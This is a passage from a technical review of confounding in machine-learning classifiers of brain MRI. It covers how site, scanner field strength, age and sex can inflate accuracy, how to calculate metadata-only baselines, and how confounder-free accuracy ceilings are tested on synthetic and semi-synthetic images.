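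Both studies also compared which parts of the brain influenced the networks. In the first, Achara and colleagues ranked brain regions by their influence on each network, then measured whether skewing the training data moved this ranking towards that of a network trained to identify sex. On the two sex-skewed datasets, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 for one type of network and 0.66 and 0.67 for the other. The correlations for race were 0.32 and 0.08. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both sides of the comparison subtract the same baseline ranking. In a test that allowed for this, only the first sex-skewed dataset gave a significant result for both types of network.

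The accuracy drop could also have occurred because a network trained on two women with Alzheimer's disease had too few examples to learn what the disease looks like in women. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of such a shortage on its own. They also used ADNI, and varied the share of women in training sets of 400 people from 0% to 100% while keeping the proportion of patients fixed. In a training set containing only men, sex cannot predict diagnosis. The share of women had only a weak effect on accuracy for either sex, which suggests that the link between sex and diagnosis caused most of the accuracy drop in the skewed datasets. This evidence is limited because Petersen and colleagues trained only 25 deep networks and could have missed a moderate effect.

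Ordinary datasets are rarely as imbalanced as the ones Achara and colleagues built. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied a Parkinson's disease classifier trained on 835 people from nine sites. They used a second model to estimate what the classifier's internal features would have been without information about sex. Removing that information changed the AUC by only 0.004, whereas removing information about site lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65.

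### Whether to remove age at all

Age is a true risk factor for dementia, and dementia also damages the brain in ways that resemble ageing, so a 70-year-old patient's brain may look like that of a healthy 80-year-old. A network trained to ignore everything that makes a brain look old would also ignore some of the evidence of disease. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) therefore argues that making a network completely insensitive to age is often undesirable.

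A network also cannot be both completely insensitive to age and perfectly accurate when a disease is more common at some ages. Suppose 20 of 100 80-year-olds have a disease, but only 2 of 100 60-year-olds. A perfect detector would flag 20 people in the older group and 2 in the younger one, so its answers would correlate with age. A network whose answers were independent of age would have to flag the same number in each group, and would make at least 18 mistakes. A more reasonable requirement is that the network's answers not vary with age among healthy people, which a perfect detector satisfies.

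*Age Correction in Dementia* (Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller, 2011) proposed adjusting scans for age before classification by "matching to a healthy brain". *Convolutional Neural Networks-Based MRI Image Analysis for the Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* describes a version that estimates how brightness changes with age at each voxel, using only healthy people, and then removes that change from everyone's scans.

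Fitting the age correction only to healthy people makes a large difference. Suppose a brain structure loses 1 unit of volume per year in normal ageing and another 10 units in disease. The patients average 75 years old and an equal number of controls average 65, with a standard deviation of 5 years in each group. The patients' structures are 20 units smaller on average, 10 because of age and 10 because of disease. A slope fitted to the controls is 1 unit per year, so the correction removes only the 10 units caused by age. A slope fitted to everyone is 1.5 units per year, because the older people are also more likely to be patients. That correction removes 15 units, including 5 of the 10 caused by disease.

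The healthy slope makes normal ageing look steeper than it is, because some older controls have early disease without symptoms. The method also needs enough healthy people of the patients' ages, as do normative models, which estimate the range of brain measurements expected in healthy people of a given age and sex. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* tested these models on samples with skewed ages and with up to ten times as many people of one sex as the other.

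Whether age is a nuisance depends on what the prediction is for. Researchers who want to know what a disease does to the brain have to account for it. *GeoSAE* (2026), which tried to label the internal features of a brain MRI network by what they represent, found that nearly every feature looked related to Alzheimer's disease until it corrected for age. It used a partial correlation, which for a feature $j$, a diagnosis $c$ and age $a$ is

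$$\rho_{jc\cdot a} = \frac{r_{jc} - r_{ja}\,r_{ca}}{\sqrt{1-r_{ja}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{ca}^2}}$$

where each $r$ is an ordinary rank correlation. If a feature has a correlation of 0.6 with age, and the diagnosis has one of 0.5, age alone can account for a correlation of 0.30 between the feature and the diagnosis. The partial correlation is then zero.

A doctor who already knows the patient's age risks counting it twice. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have a disease, but 20% of its 80-year-olds do. If an 80-year-old's scan shows nothing informative except age, the network outputs a 20% risk. If the doctor treats that figure as separate from age and adjusts for age again, the estimate rises to 54%.

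One way to avoid this is to make the patient's age an explicit input to the model, so that the doctor knows the predicted risk already includes it. Petersen and colleagues did this in the simpler of the two models they tested, a logistic regression with four inputs: age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. Age and head size can then serve as a reference, since a small hippocampus is more worrying at 60 than at 85, and in a large head than in a small one. The regression also outperformed their deep network, which was given the whole scan.

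A model can still infer age from brain scans when age is not an input. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) describes a model that follows people through repeated scans. In ADNI, age alone was a weak predictor of Alzheimer's disease, and the model still worked well without age as an input. This is good evidence that the model did not depend on recorded age, but the scans still contained information about how old each brain looked.

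A screening programme that ranks people by risk can legitimately use age as a predictor if age has the same relationship with disease in the training data as in the people screened. Pooling Alzheimer's patients from ADNI with healthy UK Biobank volunteers breaks this condition, because much of the age difference comes from how the two studies recruited. A network trained on that pool would overestimate the risk for healthy people in their late seventies, whether it inferred their age from the scan or received it as an input. Similarly, a higher rate of autism diagnoses in boys may carry over to a new clinic, but a surplus of boys that exists only because of how one study recruited will not.

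## How much accuracy metadata alone can supply

The accuracy a network could gain from site, age and sex depends on how unevenly the diagnoses are spread across them. Before training any model, an analyst can use a table of participants to calculate the metadata-only accuracy, which is the accuracy of the best rule that uses a person's metadata but no image.

### The best rule without an image

A rule of this kind has to give the same answer to everyone with the same metadata. The best it can do for each metadata value is to choose the commonest diagnosis among the people who have that value. If $P(y, m)$ is the share of all participants with diagnosis $y$ and metadata value $m$, the accuracy of the best rule is

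$$\text{metadata-only accuracy} = \sum_m \max_y P(y, m)$$

In the two-hospital example, patients at hospital A make up 0.45 of the pool and controls at hospital B another 0.45, so the sum is 0.90.

For balanced accuracy, the analyst first divides each count by the total for its diagnosis. With $K$ diagnoses, the best possible balanced accuracy is

$$\text{metadata-only balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_m \max_y P(m \mid y)$$

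where $P(m \mid y)$ is the share of people with diagnosis $y$ who have metadata value $m$. When there are two diagnoses and two metadata values, this reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_1 - p_0 \rvert$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of patients and controls with the first metadata value. At hospital A these are 0.9 and 0.1, which again gives 0.90. In this simple case the best AUC is the same number.

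Adding a variable can never lower the metadata-only accuracy. If the rule also uses sex, it can keep the same prediction for everyone at a hospital, or change it for one sex where that improves accuracy. The accuracy calculated from site alone is therefore a minimum for site, age and sex together.

### Three cohorts and four diagnoses

In *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022) pooled 1,262 T1-weighted scans from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), ADNI and SRI International. The participants were healthy controls, people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), people with HIV and no cognitive impairment, and people with HIV-associated neurocognitive disorder (HAND). The table shows how many people were in each group and, in brackets, each site's share of that group.

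| | Controls | MCI | HIV | HAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 156 (33.9%) | 148 (27.2%) | 37 (33.0%) | 145 (100%) |
| ADNI | 229 (49.8%) | 397 (72.8%) | 0 | 0 |
| SRI | 75 (16.3%) | 0 | 75 (67.0%) | 0 |

The counts come from the paper, while the shares and the metadata-only accuracies below are calculated from them.

MCI is the most common diagnosis, so always guessing MCI is correct for 545 of the 1,262 people, or 43.2%. The best rule based on site alone is to guess control at UCSF, MCI at ADNI and either of the two diagnoses at SRI, which is correct for 628 people, or 49.8%. By this measure, knowing the site adds only 6.6 percentage points.

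The best rule for balanced accuracy instead compares the percentages in each row, and predicts HAND at UCSF, MCI at ADNI and HIV at SRI. It correctly classifies everyone with HAND, 72.8% of those with MCI and 67.0% of those with HIV, but none of the controls. Its balanced accuracy is the average of these four rates, 60.0%, compared with 25% by chance.

This rule would be useless in a clinic because it never classifies anyone as healthy, but it scores higher than any network in the paper. Vento and colleagues also averaged the accuracies of the four groups. On that measure, their best network, which they had trained to suppress metadata, reached 51.9%.

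Vento and colleagues treated the task as two yes-or-no questions, whether a person has HIV and whether they are cognitively impaired. Site predicts HIV status much better than it predicts impairment. A rule that labels everyone from ADNI HIV-negative and everyone else HIV-positive is correct for all 257 people with HIV and for 626 of the 1,005 without it, a balanced accuracy of 81.1%. For cognitive impairment, the best rule based on site alone reaches only 63.1%, because UCSF and ADNI both contributed many impaired and many unimpaired people.

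If the test uses only people from UCSF, the site rule labels everyone "HAND" and its balanced accuracy falls to 25%, the same as guessing. Age and sex might still improve accuracy within UCSF if they differ between its four groups.

Metadata alone could probably supply more than 60.0% accuracy in the full pool. Average age was 51 at SRI, 67 at UCSF and 75 in ADNI, and 80% of the UCSF participants were men. If age or sex also differed between diagnoses within a site, a rule that used them could score higher. The table also groups ADNI into a single row, although ADNI scanned people at dozens of hospitals.

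### How a classifier responds when site predicts the label

The formula gives the accuracy a classifier could reach from site alone, but a classifier may not use that information. Glocker and colleagues tested whether classifiers do, using the 592 people from Cam-CAN and UK Biobank whom they had matched by age and sex. They trained random forests to predict a person's sex, a label that is almost never wrong, and changed only which people they included from each study. The last column below gives the best accuracy possible from site alone, calculated from the make-up of each dataset.

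| People included | Accuracy, rigid alignment | Accuracy, affine alignment | Site alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both studies, same sex ratio in each | 82.6% | 79.7% | 51% |
| Cam-CAN only | 81.4% | 77.7% | 51% |
| UK Biobank only | 84.5% | 81.1% | 51% |
| One sex 80% of Cam-CAN but 20% of UK Biobank | 85.9% | 84.8% | 80% |
| Women from Cam-CAN, men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% | 100% |

When the sex ratio was the same in both studies, pooling them gave an accuracy between those of the separate studies, even though the forest could have distinguished the scanners. When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, accuracy rose by 12 points with rigid alignment and by 19 with affine alignment. More data can't explain the rise, because this arrangement used only half the people (146 women and 150 men).

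The effect is clearest with affine alignment, which removes most differences in brain size. Accuracy fell by about 3 points in the balanced data but rose by more than 4 points, to 99.0%, in the fully imbalanced data. The same kind of forest identified the study from affinely aligned scans with almost the same accuracy, 98.8%.

The gain was much smaller, at 3 to 5 points, in the 80/20 arrangement, which is closer to real pooled datasets. Site alone would have given 80% accuracy, and anatomy alone about the same. Combining the two adds little because they are usually right about the same people. A researcher who saw only the inflated score of 85.9% would have no reason to suspect it, since an unconfounded forest reached 84.5% on UK Biobank.

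Glocker and colleagues also trained on one study and tested on the other. With rigid alignment, accuracy was 81.4% when they trained on Cam-CAN and 78.0% when they trained on UK Biobank. With affine alignment, it fell to 73.7% and 62.2%. Confounding does not explain these drops, because a forest trained on a single study cannot learn to associate a scanner with one sex. The cues it did learn must have looked different on the other scanner. A drop in accuracy at a new site is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut on its own.

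### Field strength in ADNI

Scanner field strength is a confounder of this kind in ADNI, a single, carefully planned study. Thibeau-Sutre, Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues (2022) showed in *MRI Field Strength Predicts Alzheimer's Disease* that ignoring field strength can bias the measured performance of networks that predict which people with early symptoms will develop Alzheimer's dementia.

The problem arose because ADNI's phases differed in both their scanners and the people they recruited. Most participants in the first phase had 1.5-tesla scans, while the next two phases used 3-tesla scanners, according to *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018). *Uncovering the heterogeneity and temporal complexity of neurodegenerative diseases* describes a 1.5-tesla sample in which all 274 people with MCI had the late form, and a 3-tesla sample in which 243 of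 the 407 had the early form. People with early MCI have milder symptoms and are less likely to develop dementia within a few years, so a 3-tesla scan is some evidence that a person with MCI will stay stable.

Counts from two other studies show how much accuracy metadata alone can supply. Petersen and colleagues list the field strengths for their selection from ADNI, which included 254 people whose MCI progressed to Alzheimer's disease and 260 whose MCI remained stable. *PANDA* (Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent selection of 297 people with Alzheimer's disease and 724 controls. The last column uses the formula for two diagnoses and two metadata values.

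| Groups compared | First group scanned at 1.5 tesla | Second group scanned at 1.5 tesla | Balanced accuracy from field strength alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive and stable MCI (Petersen and colleagues) | 72.4% | 46.9% | 62.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease and healthy (Petersen and colleagues) | 52.2% | 33.8% | 59.2% |
| Alzheimer's disease and healthy (Bhat and colleagues) | 40.1% | 21.3% | 59.4% |

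Networks usually score far above 59% when they classify Alzheimer's disease from the scan, but not when they predict progression. *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* tested a standard linear classifier on stable and progressive MCI separately at each field strength, so field strength could not help the classifier within a test. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 to 0.62 at 1.5 tesla and 0.66 to 0.71 at 3 tesla. *Parcel2Progression* retrained five earlier networks on single scans for the same task, and they scored between 59.1% and 63.8%. The comparison is rough because each study selected its own participants, but field strength alone seems to predict progression about as well as some networks do from the scan.

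Published accounts disagree about the direction of the bias. Rane, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *DeepRepViz*, write that the network studied by Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues flagged everyone scanned at 3 tesla because most people who developed Alzheimer's disease had been scanned at that strength. But in the counts from Petersen and colleagues, nearly three quarters of the progressive group were scanned at 1.5 tesla. The recruitment history fits those counts better, although a different selection from ADNI could have reversed the pattern. Metadata-only accuracy depends only on the size of the difference between the groups, and a network could exploit a difference in either direction.

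The dataset in *PANDA* also shows why the choice of score matters. About 119 of the people with Alzheimer's disease and 154 of the controls had 1.5-tesla scans, and controls were the majority at both field strengths. The most accurate rule is therefore to ignore field strength and classify everyone as healthy, which is correct for 70.9% of people. Field strength adds nothing to raw accuracy, although it adds 9.4 points to balanced accuracy.

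The people with Alzheimer's disease were also 2.6 years older on average than the controls, and 55.6% of them were men, compared with 42.5% of the controls. Either variable alone would give a balanced accuracy of about 57%. If age, sex and field strength were unrelated within each group, and ages followed a bell curve, the best rule using all three would reach about 62%. Metadata-only accuracy can therefore be fairly low even when the groups differ slightly on several variables.

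Bhat and colleagues found that a network trained only on MRI misclassified a larger share of controls as patients among those scanned at 1.5 tesla than among those scanned at 3 tesla. A network that used field strength as a shortcut would produce this pattern, because 1.5-tesla scans more often came from patients. Noisier images could also contribute.

### Baselines fitted to data

The formula is easy to apply to three sites or two field strengths. But it overstates accuracy when the metadata divide people into many small groups, because the most common diagnosis in a small group depends partly on chance. Suppose half the people in a study are patients, diagnosis is unrelated to site, and each site scanned only two people. About half the sites will have two people with the same diagnosis by chance, so the rule will appear to be about 75% accurate. With ten people per site, it will still appear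 to be about 62% accurate. If every participant had a unique combination of site, age and sex, the apparent accuracy would be 100%.

The usual way to avoid inflated accuracy is to train a small model on the metadata and score it on people it has not seen. Such a model may miss patterns that the best rule would use, especially when many sites contributed only a few people, so its score often underestimates how much accuracy metadata alone can supply.

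Leming and Im (2025), in *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, compared a neural network trained on hospital scans with a metadata-only baseline. The network combined up to 14 images per patient, including MRI, computed tomography (CT) and positron emission tomography (PET). On scans from outside the hospital that supplied the training data, it detected various forms of dementia and cognitive impairment with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.94. The baseline was a random forest trained on age, sex, ethnicity and each image's scan type, angle, slice thickness and scanning sequence. The network's AUC was higher than the baseline's by 0.275 for Lewy body dementia, 0.221 for Pick's disease and 0.154 for vascular dementia.

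Those are large gains, but the comparison favours the network. The forest classified one image at a time, while the network could use everything in a patient's record, including the mix of scans, which is itself informative. Leming and Im point out that the mere presence of a PET scan of the brain's glucose use suggests memory problems. They trained the network to disregard the type of scan, which should have reduced this advantage but may not have eliminated it. The test data also included few people with the rarer diseases, with only 9 who had Pick's disease and 26 who had Lewy body dementia.

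A baseline is particularly important in hospital data because the groups can differ widely in age. In Leming and Im's test data, patients with any dementia label averaged 60.0 years and those without averaged 42.2, with a standard deviation of about 15 years in each group. If the ages were normally distributed, ranking patients by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.80. A model with an AUC of 0.85 on those groups would therefore be only about 0.05 better than age alone.

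*Parcel2Progression* reports a much weaker baseline for ADNI. A model given age, sex, scanner manufacturer, field strength and site, but no image, distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 0.56 and an AUC of 0.58. That is below the 59.4% calculated for field strength alone in the cohort used by Bhat and colleagues. The difference may come from the participants, since *Parcel2Progression* drew on every phase of ADNI. The many small sites may also have made the model harder to fit. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff between "patient" and "healthy", was also low, so a badly chosen cutoff is not the main explanation.

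### Scoring above or below the baseline

A simple classifier trained on the internal features of the *Parcel2Progression* network diagnosed Alzheimer's disease with a balanced accuracy of 0.84. The paper presents the gap between 0.84 and 0.56 as an indication that age, sex and acquisition cannot explain the diagnostic signal. This is reasonable if it means they cannot explain all of it. But the same features also predicted field strength with a balanced accuracy of 0.96, sex with 0.85 and manufacturer with 0.83, so the network had the information to use these variables alongside real signs of disease.

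The two-hospital example shows how a network can do this and still beat the baseline. Suppose the disease sign is now a continuous measurement, normally distributed in each group, that gives a balanced accuracy of 0.80 when used alone. A network that combines it optimally with the hospital will reach 0.92, above the metadata-only 0.90. The network will be correct for 98% of the 1,800 people whose hospital points to the correct diagnosis, but for only 32% of the 200 whose hospital points to the wrong one. The disease sign alone would be correct for 80% of those 200 people.

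Results within each field strength are better evidence about *Parcel2Progression* than the gap. Balanced accuracy with the network's features was 0.81 among people scanned at 1.5 tesla and 0.85 among those scanned at 3 tesla. Field strength cannot distinguish patients from controls when everyone is scanned at the same one, so most of the 0.84 must have come from something else.

A metadata baseline also covers only the variables that researchers chose to include. Few would think of file size or compression settings, which were strong cues in Vangala and colleagues' X-rays. A variable with a metadata-only balanced accuracy of 0.50 can still improve a prediction made from the image. Field strength, for example, would do so if a network used it to correct measured volumes.

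A score below the baseline does not rule out reliance on metadata either, because the network has to infer the metadata from the image and may make mistakes. Suppose a network in the two-hospital example relies entirely on the hospital but identifies it correctly for only 80% of scans, whatever the diagnosis. It will be right when it identifies the hospital correctly and that hospital points to the correct diagnosis (0.8 × 0.9), or when it misidentifies the hospital and the true hospital points to the wrong diagnosis (0.2 × 0.1). Its balanced accuracy is 0.74, well below the 0.90 available from metadata, although it has learned nothing about the disease. Similarly, Vento and colleagues' best network scored 51.9% on the three cohorts, below the 60.0% that site alone could have given, but it may still have used site.

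## What a known accuracy ceiling reveals

The confounder-free ceiling is the highest accuracy any classifier could reach from the disease signal alone. It gives a more direct test for shortcuts than metadata-only accuracy, because a network that scores above the ceiling on new images must be using something other than the disease signal. Nobody knows the ceiling for real scans, so researchers have tried the test on artificial images, where they can calculate the ceiling.

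### Two groups of artificial images

Lu and colleagues generated 2,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, half in group 1 and half in group 2, and trained networks to tell the groups apart. Each image has blurred bright spots in three of its quarters. The strength of the spots at the top left and bottom right is $\sigma_A$, which represents the disease. The strength of the spot at the bottom left is $\sigma_B$, which represents a confounder, such as the scanner. Both follow a uniform distribution, between 1 and 4 in group 1 and between 3 and 6 in group 2.

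Values of $\sigma_A$ below 3 occur only in group 1 and values above 4 only in group 2. One third of each group falls between 3 and 4, where both groups are equally common. The best a classifier can do there is guess, and half its guesses will be wrong. The confounder-free ceiling is therefore

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 83.3\%$$

A classifier that also uses $\sigma_B$ has to guess only when both numbers fall between 3 and 4. Lu and colleagues do not give a ceiling for this case, but it is easy to work out. The two numbers are unrelated within each group, so both fall in the overlap for one image in nine:

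$$1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{17}{18} \approx 94.4\%$$

A simple rule reaches 94.4% accuracy. It assigns an image to group 2 whenever the sum of $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ exceeds 7, and it misclassifies exactly one image in 18. The confounder can thus add up to 11.1 percentage points to accuracy.

### Accuracy and dependence on the confounder

Lu and colleagues also measured how strongly the networks' internal features depended on $\sigma_B$, using the squared distance correlation (dcor²). For each pair of images $i$ and $j$, let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between their features and $b_{ij}$ the difference between their values of $\sigma_B$. Subtracting the row and column averages from each table of distances, and adding back the overall average, gives $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$. Then

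$$\text{dcor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2 \, \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}$$

The result is high when images with similar values of $\sigma_B$ also have similar features. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it detects curved relationships and works with many features at once.

The team calculated dcor² within each group and averaged the two results. Mixing the groups would make even a network that used only $\sigma_A$ appear to depend on the confounder, because $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are both larger in group 2, which gives them a correlation of 0.57 across the whole dataset.

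The table gives balanced accuracy, with dcor² in brackets, averaged over 100 training runs. A batch is the set of images a network processes before each weight update. Batch and group normalisation are standard layers that rescale features without using metadata. Metadata normalisation, the method under test, uses regression to subtract the part of each feature that the metadata explain.

| Network | Batches of 200 | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 2,000 |
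|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.1% (0.399) | 94.1% (0.464) | 94.1% (0.479) |
| Batch normalisation | 93.2% (0.331) | 93.5% (0.289) | 93.6% (0.273) |
| Group normalisation | 94.0% (0.368) | 94.0% (0.399) | 94.0% (0.435) |
| Metadata normalisation, one layer | 90.7% (0.189) | 86.7% (0.043) | 82.4% (0.028) |
| Metadata normalisation, several layers | 89.5% (0.181) | 82.8% (0.017) | 83.4% (0.003) |

The plain network scored 10.8 points above the confounder-free ceiling and only 0.3 points below the ceiling for both cues. Chance cannot explain the 10.8-point excess. On 2,000 new images, the accuracy of a network that used only $\sigma_A$ would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it would rarely exceed 85%.

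Memorisation is a more serious alternative, but use of the confounder is a much better explanation. Lu and colleagues describe the 94.1% as training accuracy, and a network can exceed any ceiling on images it has memorised. But memorisation doesn't explain why accuracy would stop at 94%. The plain network's average was also the same at all three batch sizes, and almost exactly the accuracy calculated for two cues.

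With batches of 200, a network with metadata normalisation in one layer still kept about two thirds of the 11.1 points that the confounder can add. The regression improves with larger batches, and a batch of 2,000 contains the whole dataset. Vento and colleagues tested a version that learns the regression gradually over all the training images, and it gave consistent results on the same dataset at all three batch sizes.

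A wrongly calculated ceiling can make a network that uses a confounder appear not to. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, had used the same ranges for an earlier set of 1,024 images, but gave the ceiling as 90%. Two of their networks reached nearly 95% in training, which the researchers took as a sign that these networks used the confounder. The other three reached nearly 90% and so appeared to be at the ceiling. By the calculation above, they exceeded the correct ceiling by almost 7 points, so they either still used the confounder or had memorised some of the images.

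### Measuring the distance from the ceiling

Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, turned the ceiling into a score. If $A$ is the ceiling and bAcc the balanced accuracy, the score is

$$\lvert \text{bAcc} - A \rvert$$

and lower is better. They generated 2,048 images with the same ranges and compared metadata normalisation, Vento and colleagues' penalty version, and their own recursive version, which updates the regression as each batch arrives. These are the distances from 83.3%, in percentage points, at different batch sizes:

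| Method | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10.49 | 10.49 | 10.50 | 10.52 | 10.55 |
| Metadata normalisation | 8.13 | 4.93 | 3.21 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Penalty version | 4.65 | 3.49 | 1.85 | 0.23 | 1.58 |
| Recursive version | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.19 | 0.19 |

The recursive version stayed close to the ceiling throughout, and its advantage was largest with small batches. With batches of 1,024, ordinary metadata normalisation was also within a point of the ceiling, and its dcor² was lower, at 0.003 and 0.000 in the two groups compared with 0.015 and 0.008 for the recursive version.

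The penalty version's average distance from the ceiling, 0.23 points, has a 95% confidence interval of ±1.36 over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points between runs. Individual networks must often have landed far above or far below the ceiling, and the errors cancelled in the average.

The absolute value also discards the direction of the error and can rank networks misleadingly. With batches of 2, metadata normalisation scored 8.13, slightly better than the plain network. Yet its features contained almost nothing but the confounder, with a dcor² of 0.977 in one group and 0.999 in the other, compared with about 0.4 for the plain network. A likely reason is that a regression fitted to two images is so inaccurate that subtracting its result adds metadata to the features.

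Shah and colleagues also trained networks on data that arrived in five stages, with the ranges shifting from one stage to the next. They summarised the results with the average distance

$$\text{ACCd} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \lvert R_{S,i} - A_i \rvert$$

where $S$ is the number of stages, $A_i$ is the ceiling for stage $i$, and $R_{S,i}$ is the accuracy on stage $i$ after training on all of them. From the published ranges, one can calculate what ACCd would be for a classifier that made perfect use of both cues:

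| What changes between stages | Perfect use of both cues | Plain network | Recursive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| True signal | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The plain network's accuracy came very close to the calculated values, so it was using the confounder about as fully as possible. In the last stage of the third dataset, the true signal has the same distribution in both groups, while the confounder separates them completely. A network that didn't use the confounder would score 50%, and one that did could score 100%.

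The recursive version did less well on another of their datasets, in which the confounder moved to a new part of the image at each of four stages and the ceiling was always 75%. After training on every stage, the recursive network was an average of 4.6 points from the ceiling, compared with 12.4 for the plain one. But when the team tested each network on a stage just before training on it, the recursive network was 23.8 points from the ceiling and the plain one 25.0. Moving the confounder should not affect a network that ignores it. The recursive network may have made errors because a bright spot appeared where there had been none in training, or it may have learned to ignore the confounder only in particular places.

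### Why reaching the ceiling is not enough

In Lu and colleagues' images, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ have identical ranges. By symmetry, a network that ignores the true signal and reads only the confounder also scores 83.3%. A network that uses both cues but makes additional mistakes can land on the same number. If it uses them perfectly but then gives the opposite answer for a random one image in eight, its accuracy is

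$$\tfrac{17}{18}\times\tfrac{7}{8} + \tfrac{1}{18}\times\tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

One way to distinguish these networks is to test them only on images whose $\sigma_A$ lies between 3 and 4. In that range the true signal does not indicate the group, so a network that uses only this signal should do no better than chance. The table gives the accuracies expected from the ranges.

| What the network uses | All images | Images with $\sigma_A$ between 3 and 4 |
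|---|---|---|
| True signal only | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Confounder only | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Both cues | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Both cues, one answer in eight reversed | 83.3% | 75.0% |

Lu and colleagues did this check visually by projecting the networks' features into two dimensions. The overlapping images from the two groups were separable in the plain network's features but not in those of the network with several metadata normalisation layers. Giving the confounder a different range from the true signal, as in the later stages of Shah and colleagues' datasets, would also remove the coincidence in the first two rows.

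The dcor² values also help because features that contain only the confounder have a high dcor² whatever the accuracy. But a low value does not show that the network ignores the confounder. With batches of 1,000, metadata normalisation in one layer had a dcor² of only 0.043, which looks close to independence, yet accuracy was 86.7%, 3.4 points above the ceiling. Later layers can amplify a faint trace of the confounder. dcor² also does not measure how much the confounder contributed to accuracy. In the plain network, it rose from 0.399 to 0.479 as batches grew, while accuracy stayed at 94.1%.

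A more direct test is to change the confounder and see whether the predictions change. Shah and colleagues multiplied its strength in the test images by factors from 1 down to 0, where the spot disappeared. The plain network's accuracy dropped sharply. The penalty version and an adversarial network, which trains against a second network that tries to predict the confounder, were robust at first but failed once the spot was gone. The recursive version's accuracy hardly changed.

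If accuracy stays flat as the spot fades, that is strong evidence that the network does not use the confounder. A drop is slightly harder to interpret, because every training image had the spot, and unfamiliar images can lower a network's accuracy for other reasons. In these images, though, a faint spot is a sign of group 1, so a network that relied on the spot should put more images in group 1 as it fades, and its accuracy would then fall towards 50%.

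### Why real scans have no known ceiling

Lu and colleagues could calculate a ceiling because they chose how often each value of $\sigma_A$ occurred in each group. Calculating one for a real disease would require knowing how often every pattern of brain anatomy occurs in people with and without the disease. Some recorded diagnoses will also be wrong, which lowers the accuracy that even a perfect detector could achieve when scored against them.

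The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it without training a model, using labels that express uncertainty, such as "90% likely to be a patient". If $p_i$ is the probability that image $i$ belongs to a patient, the estimate is the smaller of $p_i$ and $1 - p_i$, averaged across all images. If every label were 90% certain, the estimated error would be 10%. The estimate depends heavily on the quality of the labels, and *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that using them uncritically can make it unreasonably high. Both papers suggest using the Bayes error to detect overfitting to the test set.

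Even a perfect estimate of the Bayes error would not expose confounding, because the Bayes error reflects everything in the image that predicts the label, including traces of the scanner. For Lu and colleagues' images, it is 5.6%, which gives the 94.4% ceiling for both cues, and the plain network never exceeded that ceiling. Researchers could get a ceiling closer to the confounder-free one by using labels from doctors who judged only the anatomy. But a network might legitimately exceed that ceiling by finding signs of disease that the doctors missed.

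Studies of real scans therefore test the same network on different groups of people. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, trained networks to distinguish 122 people with HIV from 223 controls who were six years younger on average, then tested them on all 122 patients and 122 controls of similar age. The plain network's balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.4%, and it detected only 36.3% of the younger patients. A network trained to suppress age scored 74.1% on everyone and 74.2% on the matched group. These results suggest that the plain network had used age, but they do not show how close either network came to the best possible accuracy.

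### Brain images with planted effects

Semi-synthetic brain images are more realistic than images of bright spots but less realistic than real scans. SimBA (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images) is a tool that creates them by warping a template brain slightly differently for each simulated person. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) based the warps on 50 real T1-weighted scans. They represented disease with a further local change in the left insular cortex, a fold deep in the side of the brain.

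They then added a local change elsewhere as a confounder in 70% of the 1,000 simulated patients and 30% of the 1,002 controls. A rule using only this change would be 70% accurate. They made three versions of each brain: one without the confounder, one with it in the neighbouring putamen, and one with it on the opposite side of the brain. For each version, they trained the same network from the same five sets of starting weights. The table shows the average results. In the version without the confounder, "assigned" refers to the people who have the confounder in the other two versions.

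| | No confounder | Near the disease | Far from the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.8% | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| Patients detected, confounder assigned | 85.4% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Patients detected, confounder not assigned | 86.5% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| Controls misclassified, confounder assigned | 15.3% | 26.8% | 19.4% |
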